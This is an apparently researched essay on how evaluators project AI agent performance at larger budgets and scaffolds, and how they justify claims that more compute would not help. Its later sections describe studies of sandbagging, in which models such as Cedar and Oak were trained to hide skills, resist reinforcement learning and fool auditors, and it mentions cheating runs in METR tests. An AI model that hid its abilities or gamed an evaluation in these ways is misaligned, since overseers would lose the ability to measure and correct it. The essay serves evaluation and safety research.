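AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent tries to break into, provide some of the best data at very large budgets. The two ranges are The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and Cooling Tower. In May 2026, after tests with up to 100 million tokens, AISI judged that performance would probably keep improving beyond that budget, especially for recent models.

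The later analysis by McFadyen and colleagues supports that judgement for only some models. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens, and the other two had levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability. Claude Mythos Preview probably levelled off because it had few steps left to complete, so it might still gain from a larger budget on a harder range.

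Straight-line projections would have failed for both, though a score that counts steps gives some warning of a plateau. Counting only completed attacks can produce the opposite error, a projection that is too low. AISI reports that no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 20 million would have counted no completions and projected none at larger budgets. In AISI's May results, Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

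These results were for a newer version of Mythos Preview than the one AISI first tested. The two versions have different weights, so the newer version's improvement over the first doesn't show the effect of extra tokens.

Some longer tests have shown further gains. AISI says that the latest models scored even higher on its shorter cybersecurity tasks with budgets of 100 million tokens or more. It also cites MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, which worked with METR on the preliminary results. The benchmark tests whether a model can rebuild an existing program from scratch. Using up to 1 billion tokens, one recent model made progress that earlier models could not on work that would have taken a human engineer weeks.

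The MirrorCode result is good evidence that a run of 1 billion tokens can be productive. It is weaker evidence about how much a typical model gains between 100 million and 1 billion tokens. Measuring that gain would require success curves for many tasks. AISI suspects that extra computation helps most where agents can check their own work, as they can in programming, so the result may not apply to medicine or law.

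### Hiding the largest budgets

An evaluator can test a forecasting method on existing data by hiding the results above some budget, fitting the curve to the rest, and measuring the error in its predictions of the hidden results. The evaluator should also compare this error with the error from assuming that the score stays where it was at the largest visible budget, since a method that does no better than that assumption is not worth using.

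Zheng and colleagues used results from smaller budgets to predict results at larger ones in ten categories of tasks. On AutoLab, they fitted their curves to results from the first 60 per cent of the budget and predicted the rest. On EdgeBench, they used the first 8 hours of 12-hour runs. Their best method, which also used each model's scores on 29 other benchmarks, had an average error of 2.31 points. The error was 2.52 points when they fitted a separate curve to each model and 3.10 when they assumed no further growth.

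The forecasts were only slightly better than the flat line. They also extrapolated the budget by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.7. Most curves change little over such a short range, so a small error doesn't show that the method would work for a budget ten times larger.

How far the hidden results lie beyond the budgets used to fit the curve matters more than how many there are. To check a tenfold projection, the evaluator should hide all results above a tenth of the largest budget tested. If the forecast is meant to cover new tasks, the evaluator should also hide some tasks entirely. The evaluator should choose the type of curve before looking at the hidden results, because with enough formulas to choose from, one will fit by luck.

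In the invented sweep, the success rate was 20 per cent at 2 million tokens and 27 per cent at 10 million, a slope of 10 points per tenfold increase in budget. Extending that line to 50 million gives 34 per cent, close to the observed 33, while a flat line gives 27 per cent, which is 6 points too low. This gives some support for a fivefold projection from 50 million to 250 million, but it is a single test on 40 tasks and is weaker evidence for a projection to 500 million.

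### Noam Brown's proposal

Noam Brown of OpenAI (not the Brown of *Large Language Monkeys*) argues in his 2026 lecture slides, *RL for LLMs*, that safety evaluations should project the effect of inference compute. He says that safety tests usually run on budgets below $100, while a determined state could easily spend $10 million on inference. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, he also proposes plotting performance against computation and updating developers' safety frameworks to account for realistic high spending.

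There is a good argument for projecting beyond the largest budget tested, because few evaluators can spend $10 million on every dangerous task for every new model, and the alternative to a rough estimate is often no estimate. A developer who instead compares the score from a $100 test directly with a safety threshold is in effect assuming that further spending would make no important difference. An explicit projection at least gives other people a number and a method to criticise.

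Brown adds that a capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year. If so, expensive runs can give early warning of what many people will soon be able to do. That is a reason to carry out some of them, because only a real result shows that the capability exists.

The main objection is that the projection extends so far beyond the tested budget. Going from $100 to $10 million multiplies the budget by 100,000, which is almost 17 doublings. At the 5.4 points per doubling in AISI's illustration, that would add 89 points, so a model that scored 15 per cent in the $100 test would be projected to score 104 per cent. A curve that levels off would avoid an impossible score, but the level at which it flattens would be mostly a guess. By comparison, Zheng and colleagues tested forecasts over less than one doubling, and Hasan and colleagues over three.

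The result also depends on how the attacker would use the money. In an example from Brown's slides, taking a majority vote among many answers raised the score of Minerva, an older mathematics model, from 33.6 to 50.3 per cent, but the score stopped improving before 100 samples. Extending the early part of that curve would have overestimated the score at larger numbers of samples.

Brown acknowledges that projections are also uncertain for agents that work for months, writing that "the only way to know for sure is to run it for a month". An agent might lose track of its goal in the third week or discover a new approach in the fourth, and a one-day test would show neither.

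His proposal is most useful for deciding which long runs to pay for. If even a generous projection stays well below a safety threshold, a developer can reasonably spend the money elsewhere, provided the method has passed a test that extrapolated comparably far. If plausible projections fall on both sides of the threshold, the developer should run the longer test.

### The invented model at 500 million tokens

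The hypothetical evaluator can now make three simple projections from 50 million to 500 million tokens.

| Assumption | Projected success rate at 500 million tokens |
|---|---|
| Growth stops at 50 million | 33% |
| The slope from 25 to 50 million continues (6.6 points per tenfold increase) | About 40% |
| The slope from 10 to 50 million continues (8.6 points per tenfold increase) | About 42% |

The last two figures are misleadingly close, since both depend on the same few late successes. The end slope's margin of error, from about 2 to 17 points, gives a range of 35 to 50 per cent at 500 million tokens. Even that range assumes a constant slope.

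The projections of 40 and 42 per cent both require the model to pass tasks it has never solved. It has solved 15 of the 40 tasks at least once, and passing all five runs on each of those would give it 75 passes out of 200, or 37.5 per cent. Reaching 40 per cent would take at least 5 passes on the other 25 tasks, and reaching 42 per cent would take at least 9. An evaluator who finds no sign of progress on those 25 tasks has good reason to expect less than 40 per cent.

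The success rate for these runs also has an upper limit. Many of them ended before 50 million tokens because the model submitted a wrong repair, and a larger budget would not have changed that. On the 30 harder tasks, the runs used a total of 1,100 million tokens between the 25 and 50 million marks. A run that lasted for the whole interval used 25 million, so at most 43 unsuccessful runs can still have been going at the end, allowing for the tokens that the four late passes used. Two runs on the easier tasks might also have been unfinished. If all 45 eventually passed, the success rate would be about 56 per cent. A higher rate would require some other change, such as letting the model submit more than once.

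If the evaluator saved the state of the unfinished runs, continuing them is much cheaper than starting again. If 50 million tokens cost about $10, taking all 45 runs to 500 million would cost at most about $4,000. The evaluator should write down the three projections before continuing the runs. They would then learn the success rate at 500 million tokens and which projection came closest, which would help anyone who later asks about 5 billion.

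## Judging claims that more would not help

In the invented evaluation, the model never passes 25 of the 40 tasks, even with 50 million tokens per run. Someone who sees little progress in the transcripts for those tasks may claim that no realistic budget or scaffold would get the model through them. Developers rely on a similar claim when they decide that a model doesn't need stricter safeguards because nobody could get it to do the dangerous work.

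### Why a denial needs more evidence

Let *C* be all the budgets and scaffolds that the speaker means to cover, and *r* the success rate that would count as an ability. For a task *t*, the extension claim and its denial are

$$\exists c \in C:\ s(t,c) \geq r \qquad\text{and}\qquad \forall c \in C:\ s(t,c) < r.$$

A single set-up that reaches *r* proves the extension claim and refutes the denial. To prove the denial, the evaluator has to rule out every set-up in *C*, including those nobody has thought of yet.

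Within one set-up, the statistics for passes and failures are symmetric. If the model passes all five runs, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that its true success rate in that set-up is above 55 per cent. If it fails all five, the evaluator can be equally confident that the rate is below 45 per cent. When *r* is one half, five passes settle the question, but five failures do not, because the model might still succeed in another set-up.

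The demonstration has to be sound, which rules out cheating and scaffolds that supply the answer. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt elicits it. For translating French words, a prompt telling the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one containing a French–English dictionary is not. They acknowledge that this makes it hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because there might be a better prompt that nobody has found.

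Some claims that more would not help follow from the rules of the test. For example, the invented model's success rate at 500 million tokens is capped at about 56 per cent only as long as each run allows a single submission.

### Naming the actor, the budget and the period

"No realistic scaffold would help" is as hard to refute as "a larger budget could help", because the speaker can dismiss any scaffold that works as unrealistic. The template for extension claims also solves this problem for denials if it includes a date. For example, the hypothetical evaluator might write that no software company with paid access will get the model to pass half its runs on any of the 25 tasks, for $5 per run or less, over the next six months.

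The evaluator's claim would be wrong if even one company got the model to do the task. To test the claim, the evaluator would try the prompts, tools and scaffolds that such a company could use, at budgets of up to about 20 million tokens. The claim doesn't cover a criminal group that would pay $1,000 for one success, or anyone who can fine-tune the model.

The date matters because *C* grows as people publish new methods. A claim that more would not help can also be wrong because the evaluator has not tried an existing method. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games almost tripled when OpenAI changed two settings, so its first score was not its limit.

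### What a run of failures shows

If the true success rate is *p*, then *n* independent runs all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that is compatible with the failures at 95 per cent confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For large *n*, this is close to 3/*n*.

| Runs, all failures | Highest compatible success rate |
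|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

The confidence level means that if the true rate were above 45 per cent, five failures in a row would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean the rate is probably close to 45 per cent.

Reports on long tasks often rest on five failed attempts, because each run is expensive. In November 2025, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on two projects that it estimated would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours: a program for choosing when and where to stargaze, and a text adventure game. The model failed all five attempts at each project, but three of the five used an early version of the model. That leaves only two failures per project for the later version, which are compatible with a success rate of up to 78 per cent. METR treated these results as a supplement to its main measurements.

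The invented model has had five runs at 50 million tokens on each of the 25 unsolved tasks, so its success rate on any one task could be as high as 45 per cent. It has had ten runs on each task within 2 million tokens, which lowers the limit for that budget to 26 per cent. Showing a rate below 1 per cent would take 299 runs on each task. At AISI's average of $10 per run, that would cost about $3,000 per task and $75,000 for all 25.

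The 125 failures at 50 million tokens can't be pooled to put the average success rate on these tasks below 2.4 per cent, because the evaluator selected the 25 tasks for having no passes. If ten of the original tasks had a true success rate of 20 per cent, about three would fail all five runs by chance and end up in this group. The evaluator can avoid this bias by making five new runs on each of the 25 tasks and counting only those. If all 125 new runs failed, the average would be below 2.4 per cent, although a single task could still have a much higher rate.

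A low success rate per attempt may not be low enough if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a developer wants 95 per cent confidence that an attacker with 100 attempts has less than a 10 per cent chance of succeeding even once. The success rate per attempt would have to be below about 0.1 per cent, and showing that takes about 2,800 runs without a success. In general, this standard requires about 28 such runs for every attempt the attacker can make.

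All these figures apply only to the tested protocol. If the file viewer hides the faulty line in every run, 299 failures show that the model succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time with that viewer. They don't measure how often it would succeed with a viewer that shows the whole file. A plateau in the success curve also describes only one scaffold. After the first few dozen failures, an evaluator who wants to support a broad claim that more would not help will usually learn more from 30 runs in each of ten scaffolds than from 300 runs in one.

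### A procedure for elicitation

In March 2024, METR published guidelines for this kind of search. They are meant to measure what a model could do after moderate further improvement, without the evaluator having to make every improvement first. These improvements include fine-tuning, so the resulting score covers more than an extension claim does.

The model should first have basic training in following instructions, using tools and pursuing a goal, and should be no worse at these than earlier models were. It should also have the best available scaffold, which must at least let it reason step by step, use a command line and see the output, and handle tasks that are too long for the context window. If the model or scaffold has several versions, the evaluator uses the combination that performs best.

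Next, the evaluator reads failed runs on development tasks and sorts the causes into three types. The examples in this table come from the invented evaluation.

| Type of failure | Meaning | Example | What to do in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | An easy fix exists and would work on nearly any task | The model submits an untested draft with a million tokens left | Fix the problem and rerun, correct it and continue, or count the run as a success |
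| Tradeoff | An easy fix exists but might do harm on other tasks | The viewer shortens long files to save space in the context window | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the development tasks and accept the failures that remain |
| Real | No fix is obvious | The model misunderstands the algorithm | Try to fix it on the development tasks and accept the failures that remain |

The evaluator must fix every spurious failure on the development tasks. They can stop working on other types of failure once they have worked on all the major ones, or once they have dealt with the five most important causes and new ones keep appearing. They then score the model on separate test tasks, for the same reason that a tuned scaffold needs held-out tasks.

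METR also warns that a low success rate on easy tasks suggests the elicitation went wrong. It adds that nobody should exclude or repeat runs to lower the score, and that a large drop after such changes is evidence that someone is gaming the evaluation.

Counting spurious failures as successes produces a deliberately high estimate. Suppose the invented model fails 6 of the 25 unsolved tasks only because it submits untested drafts. Counting those six as solved would raise the total from 15 to 21. But if the evaluator told the model to test its drafts and ran the tasks again, the model might solve only two of the six. The higher figure is useful to a developer who wants to be cautious about a safety threshold, but it would mislead a buyer about how many tasks the model can solve.

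A "real" failure can also turn out to be fixable. One example from METR is a long task whose essential information is hard to compress into the context window, but better management of the history made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The guidelines allow for this, as they say a real failure may come from an overly simple scaffold when a better one would take a lot of work to build or find.

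Finally, the evaluators write a report and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and don't expect another team to improve much on their score. They also declare that any safety margin they used is large enough to allow for more elicitation, larger scale and the passage of time. The guidelines don't specify how large the margin should be.

A footnote limits the first declaration. Evaluators only have to vouch that no known approach would predictably bring large gains within a week. METR accepts that if another team tried 100 strategies, one of them might bring such gains. A claim that thousands of outside users couldn't get large gains therefore needs more support than this declaration provides, because some of those users will try the 100 strategies.

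METR recommends checking the declarations later by asking another team to beat the score and by comparing projections with what agents later achieve. When it published the guidelines, METR had not yet run a full evaluation with this method, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". The guidelines are part of a set of resources that METR labelled version 0.1 and described as an early working draft.

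### A bound on the next six months

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a later example of its practice, and it limits the denial to the following six months. METR assessed whether OpenAI's models could become dangerous in that time, either by making AI researchers more than ten times as fast or by becoming able to acquire resources and keep themselves running without human help. It measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for the model, with a 95 per cent interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

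To get an upper bound, METR resampled its data many times. Each sample gave an estimate of the model's time horizon and of how fast the horizons of OpenAI's models had been growing. METR projected each estimate forward as if the model had existed 60 days earlier, in case OpenAI had been using something equally capable internally. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projections.

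The result for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the measured horizon. METR thought that most other ways of extrapolating the trend would give less than 20 hours. It considered that too low for either danger, partly because agents do worse in messy real-world settings than on its tasks.

The bound covers models that OpenAI had not yet trained, so it is much broader than a denial about a single model. But it is narrower in one respect, because it assumes no major algorithmic breakthrough and no unusually large increase in computation. METR said it could not rule out either.

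It also checked whether it had underestimated the model:

- **Token budget.** Each run had up to 32 million tokens, the most METR had ever allowed, and the gains beyond 5 million were modest.
- **Scaffold.** OpenAI's Codex gave a time horizon of less than an hour, although on a slightly different set of tasks.
- **Faulty tasks.** Leaving out seven problematic tasks raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes.
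- **Cheating.** Leaving out those tasks and also counting cheating runs as successes raised it to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval of 2 to 17.4 hours.

The last two adjustments are biased upwards because METR looked for faulty tasks only among the failures. Still, the top of the final interval is above the April bound, so scoring choices could matter as much as five months of projected progress.

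METR also relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to drastically improve performance. METR did not verify this. An evaluator without such an assurance has less reason to think that no better method exists.

Later results don't settle whether the bound held. METR's June 2026 estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol fell on both sides of it, depending on how METR treated cheating, and METR considered none of them robust. The tasks were also poorly suited to checking a bound of more than 13 hours. In 2025, METR calculated that a composite agent matching the best real agent on every task would have had a measured horizon of only about 10 hours.

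### Skills hidden on purpose

With an ordinary model, nobody knows how much ability the evaluators have missed. Researchers can create a case with a known answer by training a model to hide a skill and then trying to recover it. METR's guidelines suggest running the whole evaluation on such a model to check that its score doesn't fall.

Greenblatt and colleagues did this with password-locked models. Each model learned to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The researchers then tried to restore the good performance without the password, and compared the result with the model's performance with the password. They tested models with about 7 billion parameters on programming problems, mathematics, critiques of faulty code and multiple-choice questions.

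Fine-tuning on correct solutions worked best. For tasks with long answers, one solution often recovered most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one kind of problem usually also restored performance on other kinds.

The quality of the solutions mattered more than their number. When the solutions came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often remained far below their own performance with the password, no matter how many solutions they were given.

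Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers without showing it any. This recovered most of the programming and critique skills, but it worked poorly in mathematics when the locked model was imitating a very weak one. The model then produced too few correct answers for the rewards to reinforce.

These results weaken claims that extra inference or better scaffolding would not help on tasks that people can't do well themselves. For these tasks, the evaluator has no good solutions to train the model on, and a model that fails after training on poor ones could still have a substantial hidden skill.

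In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared several elicitation techniques on password-locked models, including worked examples in the prompt, training against refusals, and fine-tuning. Jang, Falck and colleagues report in *Exploration Hacking* (2026) that the fine-tuning methods were generally the most effective. They also trained models to hold back during reinforcement learning. These models resisted the reinforcement learning, but fine-tuning on example solutions quickly recovered their skills.

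### Auditors who did not know the answer

In those experiments, the researchers knew that each model was hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could detect this without being told. The team came from AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. One group prepared five models, two of which hid skills, and another group had to identify which models were hiding skills.

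The auditors first read transcripts, tried different prompts and examined the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, and two after they were allowed to fine-tune them. Prompts were unreliable because they often raised the scores of honest models as much as those of models hiding skills. Cedar, one of the models hiding skills, imitated a small model so well that the auditors recommended Cedar as the only one fit for use.

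Training on a single correct solution was far more effective and fully restored the hidden performance of both models, although the auditors ran out of time to try it on the second model, Oak, during the game. Training against refusals restored nothing. Training on other tasks did not reliably help, because Oak hid its skill only on security challenges.

Oak's result also shows why a gain after training is hard to interpret. The password raised its score on the security challenges by 13 points, but training on one solution raised it by about 35. The extra 22 points or so may come from ability the original model had but did not show, or the solution may have taught it something new. In tic-tac-toe, most of the models reached nearly 100 per cent after training, and the obvious explanation is that the training taught them how to win. Their opponent always played the same way, so a model could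 win by repeating the moves it had seen.

The auditors also suspected one model, Yew, of hiding abilities it did not have. Yew was a copy of a small model with extra layers that did nothing, which made it look larger. The auditors gave a 95 per cent probability that it was hiding something, although the rules of the game may have encouraged them to exaggerate. They had expected better results from a model that looked so large, and they mistook its ordinary failures for concealment.

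### From hidden skills to missing tools

These experiments are good evidence that a model can fail under many prompts and still have the skill being tested. They are weaker evidence about how often evaluators miss skills in ordinary models, because a password-locked model may follow a simple rule that training can easily undo. Taylor and colleagues warn that performance may be harder to restore in models that underperform for other reasons.

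Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that if a model's hidden skill is easy to elicit, a method's success on that model is little evidence that it will work on harder cases. We also learn little about the method from its failure if the model has lost the skill altogether.

Extension claims are harder to judge in another way, because a model that lacks tokens or tools may already be trying as hard as it can. A password-locked model can do the task, as it demonstrates when given the password. In contrast, no prompt will let a model read a file that its scaffold doesn't give it access to. Greenblatt and colleagues say that fine-tuning doesn't help to estimate the gains from tools or scaffolds, and that their password-locked models test only for capabilities that some prompt could bring out.

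The hypothetical evaluator could fine-tune a copy of the model on correct repairs for other programs and then retest it on the 25 unsolved tasks. If the copy still failed, it would be less likely that the original could do the tasks but hadn't shown it. The evaluator would still have to test the better viewer and the longer runs.

### A red team in place of outside users

A developer can also support a claim that more inference or better scaffolding would not help by comparing its red team, the testers who try to get dangerous work out of a model, with the outsiders they stand in for. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* argues that the red team's best result is an upper bound on what outsiders could achieve if the team is at least as capable as they are. As long as the model and its surroundings stay the same, the developer only needs to compare the two groups' skill and labour.

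The post gives the example of a red team with 100 full-time contractors. They probably outnumber the lone-wolf terrorists who might misuse the model, and each contractor is probably more skilled. Neither the team nor the terrorists can match everyone who develops open-source tools, but both can read the same published research, so the team should keep its advantage.

The argument depends on which outsiders the developer has in mind. A team of 100 contractors working 40 hours a week for four weeks puts in 16,000 hours. If a model has a million users and one in fifty spends an hour looking for a way to misuse it, the users put in 20,000 hours. Many of them will try the same things, so the hours aren't equivalent, but the developer can no longer assume that the red team has tried more. If one user publishes a method that works, a terrorist who could never have found it can use it.

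The red team can use that method too, but only if it is still testing. If it finished in January and someone publishes a much better scaffold in June, the January result no longer bounds what outsiders can do. The post acknowledges that scaffolds and training methods might improve radically, and that a developer probably can't build a red team to stand in for the whole machine-learning research community.

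It suggests forecasting the improvements and repeating the tests as methods advance. Repeated tests work while the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can respond if a new method makes it dangerous. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't take them back, so the forecast has to cover everything outsiders might learn to do with the model for as long as they keep using it.

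## Matching the wording to the evidence

If a budget sweep shows that the model solved more with a larger budget, writing that it "could solve more with a larger budget" understates the result. Without a sweep, the same wording may be too strong. The table lists the minimum evidence needed to justify each of six common claims.

| Claim | Least evidence it needs | Commonest overstatement |
|---|---|---|
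| "We cannot rule it out" | A named ability, and an account of what the tests so far leave open | Treating it as likely |
| "The score was still rising when we stopped" | A success curve with several late passes, on more than one task | "It would have kept rising" |
| "It does better at this larger budget" | Repeated runs at both budgets with the same model and scaffold, and a gain too large to be chance | "It can do new tasks", when it only passes the old ones more often |
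| "It would do better at an untested budget" | A method that has correctly predicted hidden results over a similar increase in budget | Giving one figure with no range |
| "A better scaffold would help" | A named scaffold, tested against fresh runs of the old one on held-out tasks at equal cost | Crediting the model with the scaffold's work, or assuming other models would gain as much |
| "This actor could afford it" | The cost per success, including failed runs and checking, and evidence that the actor can get the model and scaffold | Quoting the cost of one successful run |

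Of the six claims, only the one about an untested budget always needs a forecast. The invented sweep supports "does better at 50 million tokens" and "was still rising", but it doesn't by itself support a figure for 500 million tokens.

"A better scaffold" may mean one that somebody has tested or one that nobody has built. If nobody has built it, the evaluator can only say "we cannot rule out that it would improve the model's performance", even when the fault in the old scaffold looks obvious.

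A claim about cost can easily be wrong by a large factor if it leaves out failed runs. In the invented sweep, 50 million tokens cost about $10, and no successful run cost more than $10. On the 30 harder tasks, each success cost about $32 when failed runs are included.

### AISI's cloud case study

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which staff used several models to look for security flaws in a test copy of AISI's research platform. Using under £150 in tokens, one model found a five-step attack that let an ordinary user reach other users' data. The whole project cost less than £1,000 in tokens. AISI adds that its research on inference scaling "indicates that further work with higher token budgets could yield additional results".

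The exercise is good evidence that models can find real flaws at this price. It provides no evidence about larger budgets, because AISI did not compare budgets or report how many tokens a model had used when it found each flaw. Evidence about larger budgets comes from AISI's other cybersecurity tests, such as its March study with Irregular.

Unlike the exercise, those tests contain something their designers put there to find, so a model that has failed so far may still succeed. Nobody knows how many flaws remained in AISI's platform, and a longer search might find none.

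A longer search might also produce more false alarms. Asking a model to review the source code gave the most reports of serious flaws, but an experienced engineer found that many were minor or impossible to exploit. This method was the easiest to start, but it became the most labour-intensive because sorting the reports took so much expert time.

AISI's sentence is still fair, because "could" is not a prediction and AISI names the research it relies on. But a hurried reader might mistake the sentence for a finding of the exercise. A clearer version would be: "In our other cybersecurity tests, models solved more tasks with larger token budgets. We did not test whether that would happen here."

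### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

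OpenAI based the statement on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments, and the announcement contained no scores. The claim was about what OpenAI knew, and it was strong enough to justify what OpenAI used it for, which was tightening security and pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

On 1 September, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that "we now believe Astra meets" the threshold. This is a claim about ability, with the condition "with the right tools and access". OpenAI also published some of the evidence.

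Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Since Astra might have learned about those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws that became public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-supervised tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

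The system card followed two days later and gave more of the test conditions. For the expert-led tests, OpenAI used its standard Codex scaffold with web access and up to 64 subagents (agents that work on parts of the task). The experts could not suggest ideas. Astra's first successful attack on the browser took 29 hours, but the experts then found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took no more than 12 hours.

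This is strong evidence that Astra can succeed on those two targets. It doesn't show how reliably Astra would succeed or who could afford the runs, because OpenAI doesn't report their number of attempts, token count or cost.

The threshold also requires success against "many" systems, and inferring that from two detailed demonstrations takes some judgement. Irregular's tests only partly support the inference. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, up from 34 for Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular "observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets", and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the Elite category.

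The two sets of tests may have given different results because Irregular tested Astra without public internet access, while OpenAI allowed web access. The two companies may also mean different things by "hardened".

Irregular sets a good example for reporting failures, because it describes what happened without claiming that Astra cannot breach such targets. If Astra had made one independent attempt at each Elite challenge, seven failures would be compatible with an average success rate of up to 35 per cent.

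### Two more statements about Astra

The system card applies its lower-bound caveat too broadly, to all of its capability evaluations. OpenAI suspects that Astra's knowledge of old flaws inflated its ExploitBench score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, recalled a different published one and used that instead. A score that benefits from such knowledge may be higher than the model's success rate on unfamiliar flaws, so it can't be treated as a lower bound on the ability to exploit them.

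OpenAI comes closest to denying that the model could do more in its assessment of biology, where a Critical model could, for example, help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. GPT-6 Astra missed the provisional threshold on all four current tests, and OpenAI therefore concludes that it "does not need to be treated as Critical".

The closest result was 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, on a test about viruses that researchers use to deliver genes. OpenAI ran these tests on a version of the model with fewer refusals, which removes one cause of low scores. OpenAI calls its scores lower bounds, but its conclusion includes no estimate of what longer runs or another scaffold would add.

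Sol scored 0.529 on the same test, so a stronger model did not help, but this doesn't show whether a longer run would. The evidence supports a narrower claim: "Astra scored below our provisional thresholds on four tests in the set-ups we tried, and we have not estimated how much its scores would improve with longer runs or other scaffolds."

OpenAI already has a tool that could help estimate how much better a model would do with extra inference compute and better scaffolding. For a benchmark of machine-learning competitions, OpenAI produces strong reference solutions with a scaffold that uses extra inference compute, then ranks solutions made without that scaffold against them. If the same model produced both sets, a low rank would suggest that the model could do better than it does without the scaffold.

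### What rules and frameworks require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show in other ways that they comply with the law, and enforcement starts on 2 August 2026.

Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), must test their models with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". The chapter lists test-time compute, scaffolding, tools and fine-tuning as examples of what they can adapt. Their elicitation must at least match the skills of the relevant misuse actors and the way the companies expect people to use the model, for example with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". Evaluation teams must have "adequate compute budgets", including enough for long runs and reruns.

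These requirements suit extension claims because they tie the test to a particular actor and use. But words such as "adequate" let the company decide the amounts, and the appendix on evaluations does not require a budget curve. The scaffold has to resemble the one expected in the product, but the public may never learn which scaffold the company used. The EU's AI Office can request a detailed description of the evaluations, while a published summary needs only "high-level descriptions" of the results.

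The Code requires a safety margin when a company argues that a new model is no riskier than an earlier one it considers safe. The margin must be "sufficiently wide", but the Code does not specify a figure.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reported elicitation with the Code's requirements. The reported measures include flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and pass@5 results in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A pass@5 result gives some evidence about repeated attempts but none about longer runs.

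Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines Critical cybersecurity ability partly in terms of a "tool-augmented model", but doesn't specify which tools. If a model may be sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, OpenAI plans to overcome this or use "a conservative upper bound" on its results. That works like a safety margin, but only for low scores caused by sandbagging.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, quotes OpenAI as treating any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Its author objects that the whole point of these capability evaluations is to find an upper bound, and notes that the framework doesn't discuss their details, which would include budget curves and named scaffolds.

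In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends that developers instead make a strong argument that the risk is low. This avoids fixing a budget or scaffold that may soon be outdated, but Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment.

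Anthropic's thresholds are more specific about the actor and the cost. The threshold for new chemical and biological weapons refers to a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. One test for automated AI research is whether models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, "within a factor of 5".

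Some of Anthropic's recommendations also call for claims that a model cannot do something. To argue that an AI system will not carry out sabotage with irreversible effects, a developer may need assessments "demonstrating that AI models lack the ability" to do it. A few failed runs in one scaffold would be far from enough to demonstrate that.

### How academic papers describe their tests

Academic papers often leave out the set-up that produced a score. Gringras and Salahshoor measured how often in *Frontier Lag* (posted in May 2026, revised in September). They searched OpenAlex, a research database, for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026. From 112,303 candidates, they identified 18,574 that tested named language models on applied tasks, in fields such as medicine, law and programming. They also analysed the full text of 4,766 papers.

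| What the papers did | Share |
|---|---|
| Gave the date of the evaluation (full texts) | 18.4% |
| Stated whether reasoning was on or off (full texts on reasoning models) | 21.2% |
| Stated whether reasoning was on or off (abstracts on reasoning models) | 2.2% |
| Drew conclusions about AI in general rather than the models tested (abstracts) | 52.5% |

If a paper doesn't state the reasoning mode, a reader can't tell whether the score already includes reasoning or whether turning it on would be an untested improvement. Reporting may be better in leading journals. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit in which 50.9 per cent of 159 medical papers in such journals gave the date.

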